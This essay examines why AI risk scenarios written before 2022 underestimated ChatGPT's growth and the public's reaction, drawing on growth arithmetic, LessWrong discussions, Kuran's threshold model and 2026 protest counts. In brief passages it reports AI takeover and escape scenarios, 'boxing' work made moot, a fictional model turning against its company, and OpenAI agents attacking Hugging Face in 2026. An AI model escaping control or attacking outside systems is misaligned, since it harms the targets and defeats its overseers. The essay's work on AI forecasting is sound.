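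This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions. One is that China's 10 million users were all the chatbot users in the world. Kokotajlo's figures imply that the Chinese market was worth $42 per user. If the same were true everywhere, a $2 billion market would mean about 48 million users, and the results change a great deal:

| Users in 2021 | Users in 2026 at 30% a year | 100 million reached at 30% a year | Growth needed for 300 million in 2026 |
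|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37 million | 2030 | 97% a year |
| 48 million | 177 million | 2024 | 45% a year |

With the larger starting number, Kokotajlo's forecast requires growth only moderately faster than the article predicted. The 48 million figure is rough, since companies that wanted to automate customer service probably accounted for a large share of the market's sales. But it is closer to a world total than a count of users in one country is.

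The other assumption is that users grow as fast as revenue. The 30% is a revenue forecast, and the number of users can grow at a different rate when the price changes. If revenue grows by 30% while the average revenue per user halves, the number of users grows by 160%, because 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6. ChatGPT was free. Kahn saw documents in which OpenAI forecast $200 million of revenue for 2023, which is $2 for each of ChatGPT's 100 million monthly users, even if all of it came from them. OpenAI could afford this because investors were covering its losses, which it projected at $544.5 million for 2022, excluding employee stock options. A 2021 projection of the chatbot market could not have included a company that would give its product away on that scale.

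ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, five years after the note. Reaching a billion in five years requires growth of about 151% a year from 10 million users, or about 84% from 48 million, so Kokotajlo was right to expect more than 30%.

Annual rates describe those five years reasonably well but not the first two months. ChatGPT had a million registered users on 5 December and, by the UBS estimate, 100 million monthly visitors in January. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, or one every eight or nine days over the eight weeks to the end of January. This calculation exaggerates the speed because it compares registrations with visitors, which are easier to accumulate. The Verge reported more than 30 million users two months after the launch, without saying how they were counted. With 30 million, the doubling time is between 11 and 12 days.

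Growth was also far from steady. By UBS's figures, ChatGPT had 57 million visitors in December and 123 million in January, a doubling in about four weeks. The fastest growth therefore came in the first few weeks. That pace could not have lasted, because at one doubling every eight and a half days, ChatGPT's users would have outnumbered the world's population before the end of March.

When growth is exponential, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the total. Altman expected a tenth of the users. If he had foreseen the first million and then expected ten million by the end of January, he would have expected the number to double every 17 days, which is half the actual speed. Nobody in 2021 could have estimated, to within a factor of two, how fast an unreleased product would spread by word of mouth.

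### Other fast launches

The usual comparisons make ChatGPT's first week look more exceptional than it was. Kahn notes that Facebook took ten months to reach a million users. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) gives about two and a half months for Instagram's first million downloads and about three and a half years for Netflix's first million users. But Facebook was then open only to students at certain universities, and Netflix's users paid a subscription to receive DVDs by post. Roughly six times as many people were also online in 2022 as in 2004.

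A better comparison available in 2021 was the mobile game Pokémon Go, which Niantic released in July 2016. By early August, people had downloaded it about 100 million times. Downloads are a looser measure than monthly users, and people had known the game's characters for 20 years, but it showed that a free product could reach 100 million people within weeks through phones they already owned. UBS's analysts seem not to have counted it when they said they could not recall a faster rise for a consumer internet app.

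Several launches since then have been faster than ChatGPT's:

| Product | Launch | Result | Advantage at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Go | July 2016 | about 100 million downloads in a month | famous characters |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1 million registrations in 5 days | none to speak of |
| Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter | July 2023 | 100 million sign-ups in 5 days | people could join with an Instagram account |
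| DeepSeek's chatbot app | January 2025 | about 16 million downloads in 18 days | worldwide news coverage |
| ChatGPT's new image feature | March 2025 | 1 million new users in an hour | hundreds of millions of existing users |
| Sora, OpenAI's video app | September 2025 | 1 million downloads in under 5 days | OpenAI's fame, though by invitation only |

Fortune (2025) reports that the hour in March 2025 when ChatGPT gained a million users followed a fashion for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. A million people were well under 1% of ChatGPT's existing users, so the gain reflects OpenAI's size by then more than the appeal of the pictures.

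ChatGPT's growth was therefore exceptionally fast for a product with no famous brand or existing network of users, but less exceptional among free consumer products in general. It was rarer for such a product to keep its users. Pokémon Go was losing daily players before the end of its first summer, and within a month of launching Threads, Zuckerberg told staff that more than half of those who had signed up had not stayed. ChatGPT's weekly audience kept growing for four years, apart from a dip in the summer of 2023. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the hype fades in 2024, fits Threads or Pokémon Go better than ChatGPT, though he had good precedents for treating chatbots as a fad for a couple of years.

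### The year and the month

Altman's remark that somebody should have built a chatbot earlier allows a rough estimate of how closely anyone could have predicted the date. Suppose that from February 2022, when a good enough model was available, there was a 10% chance each month that some company would release a free general-purpose chatbot that worked well. The chance that the first release would come in November, the tenth month, is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%. The chance of a release by the end of 2023 is 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91%. The 10% is an invented number, but with any figure near it, the month would have been nearly impossible to predict, while a release within the two years could have been predicted quite safely.

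A writer in August 2021 also had to guess when the model would be good enough, which widens the range by a year or two in each direction. XiaoIce had hundreds of millions of users and Replika had paying customers, so it was reasonable then to forecast that chatbots would have more than 100 million regular users by 2026, and Kokotajlo made a stronger forecast. It would have taken luck to predict that OpenAI would release one of these chatbots as a free research preview built on a model already on sale.

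The speed was partly foreseeable. Pokémon Go and XiaoIce's first three days justified giving a fast rise some probability, perhaps 10 or 20%, and describing its effects on schools, newspapers and legislatures that had no time to prepare. A scenario follows only one course of events, and most authors will choose a gradual rise because it is more likely, as Kokotajlo did.

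## Why scenario writers left the public out

Kokotajlo's preference for a gradual rise explains why the chatbots in his story spread too slowly, but not why nobody outside its AI risk community is afraid of losing control of them, or why Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tegmark wrote stories in which the public has nothing to react to. Since 2023 the writers, their readers and their critics have proposed several explanations, most of which fit some of the texts well and others hardly at all.

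### Takeoffs too fast for a public

A takeoff lasting hours or weeks would leave no time for public opinion to form. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one participant recalled that in the early 2000s people thought insight mattered far more than resources, so the usual scenario had "some bright guy building AI in his basement". Ras1513, who started the discussion, had assumed that everyone always expected a giant company to build AGI, but then conceded that it made no sense to focus on public policy if the main actor was a man in a basement.

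This accounts for the three takeover stories that depend on secrecy. But a fast takeoff determines only how a story ends. A laboratory could sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people for years and then build a system that overtakes everybody within a week. Lukas Gloor (2024), in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, notes that gradual progress at first doesn't mean that progress will stay gradual. A believer in fast takeoff could therefore have foreseen ChatGPT. Leaving the public out also required assuming that nothing short of AGI would interest ordinary people. Another participant in the 2023 discussion said it hadn't been clear until ChatGPT that "general-ish AI" would matter to the public and to regulators well before full AGI.

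A commenter under Gloor's essay thought the problem was which AI people had in mind. He associated MIRI's view with the last AI, which the mathematician I. J. Good called the last invention humanity need ever make. In his view, the AIs that come before it are cheap and mediocre. He compared AI art to machine-made T-shirts, which are worse than tailored clothes but so cheap that everyone wears them, and he expected companies to put AI everywhere at about the lowest level of competence that is profitable. ChatGPT, which was free and wrote convincing nonsense, fits that description. He still thought the last AI deserved attention, because aligning it would probably be a different kind of problem from aligning earlier ones.

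Fast takeoff can't explain why the other scenarios left the public out. Christiano's disaster builds up over years, Kokotajlo's characters live with chatbots for half a decade, and the consultants and university panels were not writing about a takeoff. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that most people who worried about AGI had originally expected a fast takeoff, though this had become less clear in recent years. He doubted that this expectation was the main reason for the lack of preparation.

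### Endings chosen in advance

Kokotajlo's complaint about authors who start from the ending suggests another reason. Public resistance makes a takeover ending harder to reach, and leaving it out is easier than explaining why it fails.

The takeover stories fit this only partly. Christiano and Hobbhahn both knew how their stories would end, and both included a public, but they made its response too weak to change the outcome. In one story populism is badly aimed, and in the other regulators are captured. Writers who work backwards from an ending seem to make the public ineffective at least as often as they leave it out.

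Gloor's essay explains the mistake more precisely. He noticed that he had made it about two subjects, the first of which was Covid. He had predicted too large a difference between countries that imposed lockdowns and countries that didn't, because he had overlooked how people behave when they read that the hospitals are full. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this behaviour "the control system".

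Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody took any care, and fear alone makes people cut their contacts by 40%, which lowers the figure to 1.5. If a lockdown then raises the cut to 60%, the figure falls to 1.0. A forecaster who ignores fear will credit the lockdown with the whole fall from 2.5 to 1.0, although it caused only a third of it. Gloor adds that, because of this, lockdowns saved fewer lives than he would have guessed but also cost the economy less.

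His second mistake was failing to foresee that a product would suddenly make people who weren't following AI aware of how fast it was moving, which made it much easier to ask governments for strong measures. In both cases, he thought, he had forecast a narrow quantity, such as infections or model ability, without asking how changes in it would affect the world. He calls the resulting futures "incongruent", such as one where hospitals overflow while restaurants stay busy, or one where a machine as good as ChatGPT appears and nobody new notices. Schubert, replying under the essay, recognised both examples as the sleepwalk bias he had described in 2016.

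Gloor suspects that detailed scenarios would help, because an author who pictures a town full of sick people is more likely to notice that they stay at home than one who thinks in doubling times. Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario supports him on public attention but less on public fear, since its public soon shrugs off the discovery that some AIs would press a button to kill everybody. That would look incongruent to Gloor, but Kokotajlo had considered the public's reaction and explained the calm. The counterfactual in which ChatGPT reassures everyone that AI is safe, which was a reply to Gloor, is not absurd either. An author can find where a story needs a reason by checking for incongruence, but the check doesn't establish whether the reason is right.

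### Distrust of government

JWS gave a different explanation in a comment on Barnett's essay, listing four causes. Two of them, fast takeoff and the habit of treating AI risk as a purely technical problem, overlap with the reasons above. The other two concern politics. JWS described the Bay Area rationalists, the community around LessWrong, as techno-optimistic libertarians who assume that governments don't know what they are doing and so won't do anything. JWS also blamed the influence of "Politics is the Mind-Killer", an essay in which Yudkowsky warned that political examples make people reason badly. JWS soon apologised for how harsh the first of these political points sounded.

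Lukas Finnveden objected that Yudkowsky's essay is measured. In it, Yudkowsky calls politics important and mainly asks writers to avoid needless digs at the other side. JWS agreed that readers had stretched the essay into a rule against discussing politics at all, but based this on personal experience of the community and did not claim that the account was exactly right.

Barnett had a better objection to the charge of libertarianism. He said he broadly shared those biases, and that they led him to the opposite forecast. A person who distrusts governments should expect them to regulate any frightening new technology, probably badly. He quoted Yudkowsky himself complaining that regulators are too cautious because they give more weight to a few visible deaths from a product than to the many unseen deaths that regulation causes. Anyone who applied that view to AI would have come close to predicting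 what happened in 2023.

SammyDMartin explained the pessimism as a reasoning error, without reference to ideology. Someone who thought it obvious in 2021 that AI would transform the world within a couple of decades saw governments doing nothing and concluded that they were incapable of acting. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, which means blaming people's character for behaviour that their circumstances explain. Officials had not acted because they had not seen what seemed obvious to that person. Before 2022, a capable government whose officials didn't yet believe in the danger would have done nothing, just as an incapable one would, so inaction was no evidence of incapacity. In 2023 more officials believed in the danger, and their behaviour began to show whether governments could act.

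Distaste for politics explains what the community prepared better than it explains the scenarios. Kokotajlo's scenario is full of politics, Christiano's has states that try to slow down, and the AI100 panels and the National Intelligence Council wrote partly to advise governments. The 2023 discussion, by contrast, contains many memories of people who didn't want a mass audience. A man who had organised volunteers to build educational websites said that the movement's thinkers had little faith in the wider public conversation and had sometimes discouraged outreach. Others remembered people around MIRI resisting mass persuasion, and one suggested they feared a movement full of people who couldn't argue the way the site expected.

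Some people on LessWrong also objected to the 2022 competition for short arguments about AI risk because they thought it was too close to advocacy. One of its organisers said norms against advocacy had a chilling effect. In 2023, one participant still called every new recruit a liability and said it would be a nightmare if 30 million Americans decided that AI mattered more than anything else.

### Opinions that change all at once

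Shah had foreseen that alignment would become a mainstream subject but had assumed that public opinion would shift gradually. Another participant pointed out that for 15 years the economy and health care had been "orders of magnitude more salient" to the average person than AGI, with no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the 1989 collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran had shown why a long calm is weak evidence that the calm will continue. He argued that people hide opinions they expect to suffer for, which he called preference falsification, and that each person speaks out only when enough others already have. The share required varies from person to person.

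Imagine ten people whose thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the group. The first protests whatever the others do, which makes 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there. Now suppose the second person has a bad day at work and his threshold falls from 20 to 10%. He joins the first, which makes 20%. That brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer counting protesters beforehand would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

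Kuran reported a survey that asked East Germans, the year after the revolution, whether they had expected it. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The 18% who had expected slower change resemble Shah. Kuran found the figures especially striking because people usually exaggerate how much they foresaw.

His theory suits the experts of 2023 better than the general public. Pew's respondents answer in private, so hidden worry should have appeared in the polls before ChatGPT, and the rise afterwards looks like a real change of mind. Researchers and executives, however, had something to lose by talking about extinction. In the summer of 2022, Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely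 bad, such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Even so, far more researchers gave such estimates in the survey than said anything similar in public. The following May, a one-sentence statement with famous signatories was enough to get hundreds of them to speak publicly.

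Kuran predicted that revolutions would keep surprising people, because nobody can observe thresholds, but he could not say where or when the next one would happen. A scenario writer in 2021 could have learned from him that a sudden change was possible and worth covering. After August 2022, a writer who knew both Kuran's work and the survey might have guessed that experts would speak out in large numbers once someone respectable did so first, though that guess is much easier to make in hindsight.

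### What forecasters asked about

Gloor's criticism that people forecast narrow quantities fits the best-known forecasting questions of the time. One of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, open since 2020, is when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must converse well enough to pass for a person, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The system would count even if its makers never let anyone else use it.

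The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 people about threats to humanity. About half were forecasters with excellent records, and most of the rest were specialists. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the scores that models would reach on several tests, and the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but an AI achieved it in 2025. The tournament ended about a month before ChatGPT's release.

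Hendrycks had thought about the same kind of test score and asked how it would affect Google. Gloor found that he had missed that additional step in his own thinking, and a forecasting question could have prompted people to take it. Pew published its first figures on concern about AI in March 2022. "Will a majority be more concerned than excited by the end of 2023?" would have been a clear question with a reliable source, and the answer turned out to be yes. Someone may have posted a similar question, but nobody who claimed foresight in the 2023 discussion cited one as proof.

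Some writers did consider the public. In 2020, SammyDMartin wrote that people underrate how strongly societies respond to crises, and suggested that this might apply to AI. Schubert had written an essay on the same subject four years earlier. Both arguments were general and gave no date or number, so nobody could have scored them.

Few people had the time to go further. The former member of the Future of Humanity Institute who had proposed exchanges between ethics and safety researchers said that the institute knew of dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation, but that they got about a fifth of one junior person's working time. An early project to test ways of talking to the public about extinction stalled for lack of staff. In hindsight, he thought the institute had made the right choices, because *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by his colleague Toby Ord, had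 reached people at the United Nations. Another participant recalled that GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, during the pandemic, when people had less attention to spare.

Gloor also knew of nobody who had highlighted the commercial path that AI actually took. Companies released increasingly capable tools for profit and connected them to the internet, while safety researchers set up tests with no agreed way for a bad result to stop a release. Earlier writers had put much effort into "boxing", the question of whether people could keep a dangerous AI off the internet, and the companies made much of that work irrelevant.

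A commenter, evidently the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala, replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios. He cited a 2015 paper with Roman Yampolskiy and a 2018 book chapter, both of which discussed the financial incentive to deploy increasingly sophisticated narrow AI until it became AGI. The chapter included a diagram showing escape from a box as only one of the ways an AI could get loose. He admitted that he had missed the culture of releasing models, because foreseeing it required the idea of general pre-trained models. Another reader joked that it was Sotala's fault for hiding the idea in chapter 22 of a book. The reader had bought the book but never seen the chapter.

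Sotala's reply is good evidence that someone had foreseen in print the release of AI for profit. He did not claim to have foreseen how the public would respond. The path he described concerns what companies would want to do, and Kokotajlo could not confidently predict more than that with his method either.

Some participants rejected the whole inquiry. One accused Ras1513 of "massive hindsight bias", because the community could have prepared for so many other possible worlds and been wrong. The participant who denied that the community had been unprepared conceded that someone who thinks only strict international treaties can save humanity could fairly call the response a failure. Another found it astounding that a group of "contrarian weirdos" had done so well, though doing well after a surprise doesn't show that the group expected it.

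The objection about hindsight is a good reason not to blame anyone for having no plan ready in November 2022, since plans take years of work and most would have been for events that never came. It is a weaker defence of the scenarios, because a writer could have included a frightened public in a few extra paragraphs. Gloor wondered about hindsight bias too, and thought it perhaps unfair to expect anyone to have described the language-model path before GPT-2 appeared in 2019. He argued that a ChatGPT moment became foreseeable as a possibility somewhere between GPT-2 and the aftermath of GPT-3. By his standard, Bostrom, Tegmark, McKinsey's researchers and the first AI100 panel have an excuse, but people writing scenarios in 2021 do not.

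### Whether later writers put the public back

In 2021 Kokotajlo abandoned the continuation of his AI story because, he said, he had "chickened out". He published it in April 2025 as *AI 2027*, written with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Alexander announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 story "got it all right", then immediately noted exceptions, such as the year in which an AI beat people at Diplomacy.

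The public plays a much larger part in the new scenario. In late 2026 AI has started to take jobs, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, many people fear that the next wave will replace them, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. By July 2027 a tenth of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend, but 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The public sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal its jobs. In August the White House responds to AI's deep unpopularity with job training and unemployment insurance, but keeps racing China. In October a whistleblower tells the press that OpenBrain's newest model has turned against the company, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

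*AI 2027* described its account up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, so it is fair to check its forecast of a protest in Washington. Protests against AI grew during 2026. On 28 February campaigners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called it the biggest AI protest yet in Britain, where a similar one the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. In San Francisco the activist Michaël Trazzi led a series of marches asking every AI lab to pause if the others would. He called the March one the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

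In July he led a larger one, though Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower turnout than Financial Express did. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that marchers in September asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* covers a November rally for a treaty between the United States and China, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covers a march in London later that month.

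| Date in 2026 | City | Number of people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | about 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, by the organisers' count | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco | nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Financial Express |
| 11 July | San Francisco | about 400, or over 200 | Financial Express; Hindustan Times |
| 17 September | San Francisco | dozens | Africanews |
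| mid-November | San Francisco | about 150 | Enikos |
| late November | London | hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

Even by the organisers' count, the biggest of these was a twentieth the size of the protest in *AI 2027*. In San Francisco, the September and November crowds were smaller than July's, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. Trazzi's group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for November, so the San Francisco crowd that month was only part of the day's total.

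Counting marches probably understates the opposition, because some of it is local and has nothing to do with extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* mentions 200 people who marched on Virginia's state capitol early in the year to protest against data centres. A crowd of 10,000 also usually needs an organiser such as a trade union or a political party, which the AI campaigns did not have. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that dislike of AI would be widespread and that fear for jobs would feed it. It overestimated how many people would act on that dislike, at least judging by the marches with published counts, as one might expect when so few people name AI as the country's main problem.

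The scenario also keeps some of the old secrecy. OpenBrain withholds its best models, and only its staff, a few officials and foreign spies know what they can do. The public's understanding falls further behind, and people learn of the danger only through a leak. In the real summer of 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic then published accounts of what their own agents had done.
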